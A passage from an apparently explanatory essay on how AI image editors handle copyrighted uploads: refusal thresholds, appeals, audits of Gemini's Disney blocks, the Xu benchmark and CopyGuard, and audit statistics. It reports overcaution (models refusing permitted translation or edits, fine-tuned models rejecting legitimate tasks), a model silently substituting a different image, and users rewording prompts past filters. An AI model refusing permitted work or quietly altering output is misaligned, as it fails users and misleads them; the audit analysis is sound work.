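In the example above, a flagged request has a 23% chance of being forbidden, just above the 0.2 threshold. Refusing all 38,700 flagged requests means wrongly refusing 29,700 innocent users. Making all the edits means 9,000 wrong compliances, which are as bad as 36,000 wrong refusals if each counts as 4. Refusing flagged requests is therefore slightly better, but if a wrong compliance counted as 3 wrong refusals, the service would do better to ignore the flags.

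The costs should differ by request. Repairing a grandparent's portrait might have a C_r of 3 and a C_c of 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.86. Removing a stock agency's watermark might have a C_r of 0.5, because a paying customer can download the clean file, and a C_c of 8, which puts the threshold at about 0.06. These numbers are invented too, but it seems right that the threshold is higher for the portrait. The formula also supports partial refusals. Leaving a studio's stamp on a repaired portrait does the user very little harm, so a service can do that on much weaker evidence than it would need to refuse the repair.

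A service that can't verify permission will make mistakes at any setting. An illustrator might object to weighing her consent against a stranger's convenience, but a strict enough filter could also stop her editing her own drawings. Even a company that never decides how to weigh wrong refusals against wrong approvals does so implicitly when it sets its filter. Providers have evidently made very different choices. On the same prompts for characters, celebrities and logos, Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% and Amazon's Titan Image G2 about 50%.

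C_r and C_c should include the losses of users and rights holders, whether or not they ever complain. A wrongly refused user often just leaves, and an unknown illustrator may never learn that someone copied her fox, whereas a studio can sue. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore protect studios too much and barely protect illustrators. In the same tests, models refused prompts for the better-known subjects only 1.2 times as often as for the others, which is limited evidence that companies do this on purpose. But even the less famous subjects were established characters, celebrities and brands, and none was comparable to an illustrator with one portfolio page.

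### When a question is better than a guess

Suppose that asking a question costs 0.15, for the user's time and irritation, and that everyone answers truthfully. The service then learns what it needs and makes the right choice, so asking always costs 0.15. With the same costs of 1 and 4:

- Asking beats editing when 0.15 < 4*p*, so when *p* is above about 0.04.
- Asking beats refusing when 0.15 < 1 − *p*, so when *p* is below 0.85.

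That range is very wide, and it depends heavily on users' honesty. Let *f* be the share of people with forbidden requests who lie and get the edit. The expected loss from asking is then 0.15 + 4*fp*, because the model still makes some forbidden edits. Asking beats editing when *p* is above 0.15 ÷ [4(1 − *f*)], and beats refusing when *p* is below 0.85 ÷ (1 + 4*f*).

| Share who lie successfully | Ask when *p* is above | Ask when *p* is below |
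|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 81% or more | Never worth asking | Never worth asking |

Lies cause most of their harm at the upper end of the range, where the service already has good reason for suspicion. As lies become more common, the range narrows toward the original threshold of 0.2.

Refusing all 38,700 flagged requests would have a total cost of 29,700. Asking users instead would reduce that to about 5,800 if everyone answered truthfully. If half the people with forbidden requests lied, the total would be about 23,800, which is still lower than refusing everyone. If three quarters lied, it would rise to about 32,800, and refusing everyone would be the better policy.

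The signed fox drawing is a harder case. Given the mismatched signature and the portfolio page, there was a 61% chance that the user lacked permission. If the policy forbade all those edits, asking a question would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in ten of the users without permission lied successfully. Too many would surely get past "Do you have permission?", but asking for the pencil sketch might work. The service could also ask more freely if the user only wants to practise watercolour, since the harm from wrongly complying would then be much less than 4.

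Honest users can also change the calculation by giving up, as most of Walmart's photo customers reportedly did when they saw a copyright message. If 20% of innocent users leave when asked, and everyone else answers truthfully, the lower limit for asking doubles to about 0.08, while the upper limit barely changes. A service should therefore be slower to question people whose requests look ordinary.

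### Appeals, verified owners and clear reasons

A wrong refusal does less harm if the user can get it reversed. If a quick appeal lowered C_r from 1 to 0.4, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.09, so a company with a good appeal process could reasonably refuse on weaker evidence than a company without one.

Human review of appeals is expensive but possible if few people appeal. On YouTube, uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of automatic copyright claims. If 1% of the 38,700 flagged users appealed and each case took five minutes, a million uploads would require about 32 hours of review. A service with 100 million uploads a week would need about 80 full-time reviewers. But at that appeal rate, nearly all the wrongly refused users would get nothing from the process, so the company should use successful appeals to correct the filter for everyone else.

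The appeal also has to reach whoever made the decision. Scenario can review blocks from its own checks, but it can't lift a block by Google or OpenAI, so a studio that pays Scenario may have nobody to appeal to. Providers could fix this by accepting appeals that resellers pass on.

People who edit their own work every week would be better served by proving ownership once than by appealing each time. A photographer could verify a name and a portfolio site, and a studio could register its characters and list the contractors allowed to use them. When a filter recognised a registered work, the service would check the account before deciding. Scenario offers a small part of this. Business customers can turn on an extra check for intellectual property, and their administrators control its filters. Those settings don't affect the model provider's checks.

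Verified accounts would attract false claims. Alongside Koebler's *AI-Powered Copyright Hell* (2026), 404 Media reported in November that a company founded the year before had claimed the copyright in a musician's five-year-old recording, and that the musician couldn't reach a person. The same could happen with pictures if an editing service let the first person to register a drawing lock out its illustrator. Verification should cover only the works listed, and a human reviewer should be able to suspend it while a dispute is open. It should also be optional, because most people will never register their holiday photographs.

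Giving clear reasons for a refusal is the easiest of these remedies. In *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, Cheche, a paying Gemini user, complained of losing hours because the system blocked harmless changes to a personal photograph without explanation. The most urgent request was for immediate explanations, ahead of softer rules. Cheche blamed rules about people's identity rather than copyright, and later reported that the problem had cleared up within 48 hours.

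The usual argument for keeping the reason for a refusal secret is that it would help people evade the filter. This has some force for a hidden fingerprint, though the service could still name the matched work without revealing how close the match was. It has almost no force for a watermark the user can see. A one-line notice would have helped the photographer whose upload Adobe's system ignored. If the watermark was the cause, the photographer could have shown that the name on it was their own. If something else was the cause, nobody would have needed to discuss copyright.

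## Auditing the behaviour

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter telling it to stop copying and displaying Disney's characters. By February 2026, Google was blocking requests for those characters in Gemini and in its image model, Nano Banana. For Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*, a reporter tried explicit and subtle requests, and Gemini refused them all. Yet when reporters uploaded a photograph of a Disney character that month, Gemini turned it into a figurine. Gemini also drew Shrek, who belongs to another studio.

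An audit is a planned test of whether a system does what its policy says. Four requests would have been enough to find this gap:

| Owner | Character named in the prompt | Character in an uploaded photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Disney | Refused | Made the figurine |
| Another studio | Drew Shrek | Unknown |

The figurine is plainly a failure, because it shows a character that Google had decided to block. The Shrek image is harder to judge. If Google's rule is to block characters whose owners have complained, Gemini was right to draw him. But Google's published policy forbids users from infringing anyone's intellectual property, so it gives no reason to treat the two studios differently. An auditor therefore needs a written rule and an expected response for each request before testing starts.

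The date also matters, because Android Authority found that Gemini was still drawing Disney characters on 13 and 23 December, after the letter. Around the time of the letter, a Google spokesperson pointed to two existing controls, but neither checks pictures that users upload to Gemini. Google-Extended lets websites limit how Google's AI uses their content, and Content ID applies to YouTube.

Google may have closed the gap since then. Scenario describes Gemini as the most restrictive of the image models it offers, which suggests that it has, but repeating the figurine test would give much better evidence and take only a few minutes.

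Licences also change the expected response. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 250 characters to OpenAI for three years. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, November 2026) reported that Disney would work with Adobe on generative models tailored to its properties. A Disney artist using such a model should get an edit that Gemini should refuse a stranger. The auditor has to check which licences are in force on the day of the test and whom they cover.

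### A benchmark of copyrighted text in pictures

Xu and colleagues published one of the closest benchmarks, which tests whether vision-language models respect copyrighted text shown to them as an image. The 250 sources were 100 book excerpts and 50 each of news articles, song lyrics and pages of software documentation. They presented each source once without a copyright notice and four times with one. The notice was either a general "All rights reserved" or the work's own notice, and it appeared either in the image or in the accompanying text.

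For each version, they asked the models to repeat the text, extract part of it, paraphrase it or translate it, with ten wordings for each task. That makes 250 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 50,000 pairs of a request and a picture. They tested 12 models on these pairs and used GPT-4 to decide whether each reply was a refusal.

The average refusal rate without a notice ranged from 61.7% for GPT-4o to 0.6% for Gemini 2.0. None of the eight open models averaged more than 7.3%. The table gives the averages for the four commercial models with each work's own notice. The last column shows the effect of CopyGuard, the checking tool that Xu and colleagues built.

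| Model | No notice | Notice in the picture | Notice in the text | No notice, with CopyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 29% | 29% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7% | 20% | 28% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4% | 62% |

Copyright notices made little difference to most models, though Claude 3.7 refused about three times as often when one appeared in the picture. GPT-4o refused more often when the notice was in the text, but a notice in the picture had almost no effect on it. The results for notices in the picture are the most relevant to an editing service, because the notice on an uploaded photograph is usually part of the image.

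CopyGuard checks the work's copyright status and the user's request while the model prepares its normal answer, so it adds no delay to harmless requests. A risky request needs one more call to the model.

With CopyGuard, Gemini 2.0 refused every request to repeat a text, up from about one in a thousand, but it still refused only 27% of requests to extract or paraphrase one. GPT-4o also refused more requests overall with CopyGuard, but it refused 87% of translation requests, down from 95%.

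Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning did worse. Models they trained to be more aware of copyright still couldn't tell whether a work was currently protected, and often rejected any material they were given, even for legitimate tasks. This resembles the learned shortcut of refusing whenever a copyright sign appears.

### What the benchmark counts as correct

A company could not use these scores to judge an image editor. The models answered in text, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an editor would keep a watermark or redraw a character. Newer models have also replaced all four commercial ones.

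The benchmark's choice of correct answers is a bigger problem. One of the prompts used to build the extraction task asks only for the first sentence of the text in the picture, and the benchmark rewards a refusal. It also rewards refusing to translate a news article for someone who can't read the language. Xu and colleagues say they were not applying a strict legal test, and point to the risk of systems that retrieve and redistribute works on a large scale. But OpenAI's Model Spec now tells models to carry out limited transformations, such as translation, of content that users provide. Under that policy, many of GPT-4o's refusals would be mistakes, and Gemini 2.0 might score higher than GPT-4o.

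Refusal rates can also misrepresent how much a model copies. Xu and colleagues measured copying separately with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the original's wording appears in the same order in the reply. When asked to repeat a text, Claude 3.7 refused 22% of the time and Gemini 2.0 almost never, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have ranked Claude as more careful. But Claude's replies overlapped with the original by 75% on average, compared with 49% for Gemini's.

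The grader's instructions count an irrelevant answer as an indirect refusal, which adds some uncertainty. A model that misread the picture and wrote about something else could get credit for respecting copyright. For an image editor, the same rule would count a botched edit as a refusal.

### What system cards leave out

None of the nine result categories in OpenAI's Images 2.5 card is for intellectual property. Copyright cases could fall under "wrongdoing", which OpenAI doesn't define, or "other", whose examples include religious figures and "image-based requests", but readers can't tell. OpenAI's Deployment safety page describes the Images 2.6 card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Provenance tools show where a picture came from but don't test whether a model respects someone's rights in it.

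The test in the 2.5 card also couldn't measure wrong refusals, because OpenAI wrote every prompt to try to produce a forbidden picture. To cover copyright, a company would need to add requests that its policy allows, such as one from a photographer restoring her own work.

A safe picture may not help the user either. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two image models handle unsafe typed prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to produce a safer picture without telling the user. Seedream 4.5 tended to refuse outright, but failed badly when a prompt got past its filters. On prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Nano Banana Pro scored 54% for safety and Seedream 4.5 scored 19.67%.

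These tests concerned general safety, but the same difference would matter for protected work. If a user uploads an illustrator's drawing of a fox and the model draws a different fox without saying so, an audit that counts only refusals will record an ordinary edit. The auditor needs to record that the model substituted a different image and whether it told the user.

### Building matched pairs

The most useful tests use pairs of requests that differ in only one respect, as the training pairs do. The auditor can then attribute a difference in the responses to that change.

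| Comparison | First version | Second version | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named or uploaded | "Make a figurine of" a studio's character, by name | A photograph of the character, with "make a figurine of this" | The same response |
| Famous or unknown creator | A studio's mouse with a copyright notice, for shirts on sale | An illustrator's mouse with her notice, for shirts on sale | Decline both and offer a new design |
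| Own or another's work | The illustrator uploads her signed fox and the pencil sketch, and asks for a print file to sell | A stranger uploads only the signed fox and asks for the same file | Edit for the illustrator and ask the stranger about permission |
| Early or late in a session | "Remove the agency's watermark" as the first instruction | The same instruction after four harmless edits | Refuse both |

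As in training, the pair for own and another's work needs a difference that the service can see, which here is the pencil sketch.

Each comparison also needs requests that the policy allows. For the famous and unknown mice, the auditor could add a parody of each. A service that refuses all four requests would treat the two creators equally, but it would wrongly refuse both parodies.

An outside auditor can run nearly all these tests from ordinary accounts. To test work by unknown creators, it could pay illustrators for new drawings and for permission to use them in the tests. Ownership would then be clear, and the model would be unlikely to have seen the drawings in training. The auditor would also avoid using people's work without their consent to test a rule about consent. For the famous characters, it can publish only the counts and a few examples.

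Outsiders can't tell whether the chat model refused a request or a filter blocked it. The provider can, and it should record which layer acted each time. If the input check missed the uploaded figurine, retraining the chat model may not fix the problem.

### Grading the results

Graders should separately record which of the five responses the service gave, how much of the protected part remains in the picture, and whether the result does what the user asked. They shouldn't know which company's model they are grading. To judge similarity, they need to see the upload beside the result.

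At least two people should grade each result independently, with a third settling disagreements. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when one answer is rare. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched human graders on 99% of 300 replies. Without notices, the 12 models they tested refused about 10% of requests on average. If two graders each answered "refusal" at random 10% of the time, they would still agree on about 82% of replies, because both would usually say "no refusal".

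Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If the 300 replies had the same mix, kappa would be (0.99 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.94. That is a very good result, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But deciding whether a reply is a refusal is fairly easy. If two people agreed 90% of the time on whether a new cartoon mouse is too close to a studio's, and each called 10% of the mice too close, kappa would be only 0.44. The company should then look at the disputed mice and rewrite its definition before relying on the scores.

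Automatic graders can check far more pictures than people can, but even small error rates distort the measured failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a model wrongly keeps a protected character in 1% of results, and the grader catches 90% of those failures but also flags 2% of the good results. The measured failure rate will be 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged results, and use their findings to correct the measured rate.

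### How many tests are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Xu and colleagues checked CopyGuard for wrong refusals with 80 requests about uncopyrighted text and 80 harmless requests about copyrighted text, such as asking for a summary or the author's name. Neither set produced any refusals. The published results for these sets cover only one model, the small, open LLaVA-1.5 7B.

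If the true rate of wrong refusals is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 80 independent tests is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. So the result rules out high rates but is compatible with CopyGuard wrongly refusing about one request in 27. At OpenAI's scale of 4 billion images a week, that rate would mean nearly 150 million wrong refusals.

| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
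|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The extremism results in the Images 2.5 card prompted the first row. OpenAI reports that 84.6% of pictures were safe, 15.4% were blocked and no forbidden pictures got through, compared with 2.56% getting through for Images 2.0. These percentages would fit a set of 39 prompts, with the older model failing once. If the test used 39 prompts, the zero is encouraging, but the failure rate on prompts of this kind could still be up to about 7%.

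OpenAI handles the comparison between models well. It gives both models the same prompts and applies McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where their outcomes differ. OpenAI reports that none of the changes in the share of forbidden pictures shown to users was statistically significant on that test. It also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to a fixed set of hostile prompts.

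The same test suits an audit of matched pairs. Suppose that an auditor runs 200 pairs, each with a famous creator's work and an unknown creator's work:

- The service handles both correctly in 150 pairs.
- It handles both wrongly in 10.
- It is right only for the famous creator in 34.
- It is right only for the unknown creator in 6.

The service is right 92% of the time for famous creators and 78% for unknown ones. The 40 pairs with different outcomes split 34 to 6 in favour of famous creators. If fame made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 audits. The service therefore almost certainly protects famous creators better.

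Detecting smaller differences takes more pairs. If the true split among pairs with different outcomes were 70 to 30, the auditor would need about 47 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a fifth of all pairs had different outcomes, the auditor would have to test about 235 pairs in total.

#### Many prompts about the same few works

Fifty thousand tests sounds like plenty, but Xu and colleagues used each of their 250 sources 200 times. A model that recognises one famous song will probably recognise it in all 200 tests, so those results aren't independent. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as:

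*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number per source, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 50,000 tests are equivalent to about 4,600 independent tests if *r* is 0.05, and about 1,200 if *r* is 0.2.

An auditor with a fixed budget should collect more works before writing more versions of each prompt. For an image editor, 250 drawings with four requests each will usually give a better estimate than 25 drawings with 40 requests each.

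### Repeating the tests

Image models usually start from random values, and chat models can word the instruction to the generator differently each time, so identical requests can get different responses. A user who gets a refusal can try again. If a service wrongly removes a watermark in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one picture without the watermark.

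The auditor should run each request perhaps ten times and report both the average failure rate and the share of requests that fail at least once. The average describes an ordinary user's experience, and the second figure is closer to what a persistent user can get. Repeats of one request still count as tests of a single work in the sample-size calculation.

When repeating a test, an auditor should sometimes follow the service's own advice. Android Authority quotes Gemini's refusal to a request for Disney characters, which cited "concerns from third-party content providers" and told the user to edit the prompt and try again. Many people would do that, so the auditor should try the obvious rewordings, and then the same request with a picture attached.

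The whole set also needs to run again after each update to the model, the filters or the policy. A small fixed set could run every day. Uploading a photograph of each blocked character daily would have shown Google, within a day of the change, whether its new rule covered uploads. Each record should include the date, the model version, the country, the app or API used, and the exact wording of any refusal.

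### Monitoring real requests

Prepared tests can miss problems that appear only in ordinary use. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring of live and past activity and now pays more attention to how harm appears in its products, but the 2.5 card contains no copyright figures from that work.

A provider can start by auditing the requests its filter blocks. In the earlier example of a million uploads, the filter flagged 38,700 requests, and 77% of those flags were wrong. A random sample of 400 flags would be enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

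Missed violations are much harder to count. In the same example, the filter passed 961,300 requests, of which 1,000 broke the policy. A random sample of 2,000 passed requests would contain about two violations. The provider should therefore sample more heavily where violations are likely, such as edits in which text recognition found an agency's name in the upload but not in the result. It can then give those cases less weight in the overall rate, so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate it. A smaller random sample of everything else will sometimes turn up a kind of violation nobody expected.

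Reviewers often can't tell whether a user had permission, and appeals provide evidence only about the few users who make them. A provider could instead pick blocked users at random and invite them to send evidence such as a licence, a sketch or other frames from the same shoot. Some won't reply, but those who do should be more representative of blocked users than those who appeal.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since staff look at their pictures. A service can limit this by deleting samples after grading, blurring faces when they don't matter, and using automatic checks for clear cases such as missing watermarks. It should tell users that staff may review their images.

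Auditors can spot possible problems from patterns in requests and refusals, without opening any images. If many users reword a request after one kind of refusal and then succeed, either the first refusal was wrong or the filter is easy to get round. Reviewing a sample of those cases would show which. A sudden rise in refusals on one day probably means somebody changed a filter.

### What to publish

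A reader who wants to know whether a service treats photographers and their customers fairly needs more than one overall score. A useful report would include:

- the written policy that the graders applied, with examples of borderline cases;
- separate rates of wrong refusal and wrong compliance for each comparison, with margins of error;
- the number of different works and owners, as well as the number of prompts;
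- the results of repeated runs, including how many requests failed at least once;
- how often human graders agreed, and how accurate any automatic grader was;
- the dates, model versions and ways of accessing the service.

The company should also say how many wrong refusals it is willing to accept to prevent one wrong compliance. Otherwise, readers can see the error rates but can't tell whether the company achieved the balance it intended.

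Companies have a reason to keep these figures private, because rights holders may quote them in court. The studios suing Midjourney are already collecting evidence about its models. A company could argue that measuring and fixing failures shows it intends to prevent infringement rather than encourage it. That argument seems reasonable after *Cox*, but it may not help against a claim that the company made the copies itself, so voluntary publication will probably remain patchy.

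An independent auditor could publish the rates even if the company won't. The auditor should keep part of its test set secret, because a company that knows every picture in advance can train its model to pass. The auditor can release the secret part after a year and replace it with new drawings. Before publishing, it should tell the company about any easy way to remove watermarks and allow a short, set period to fix the problem.
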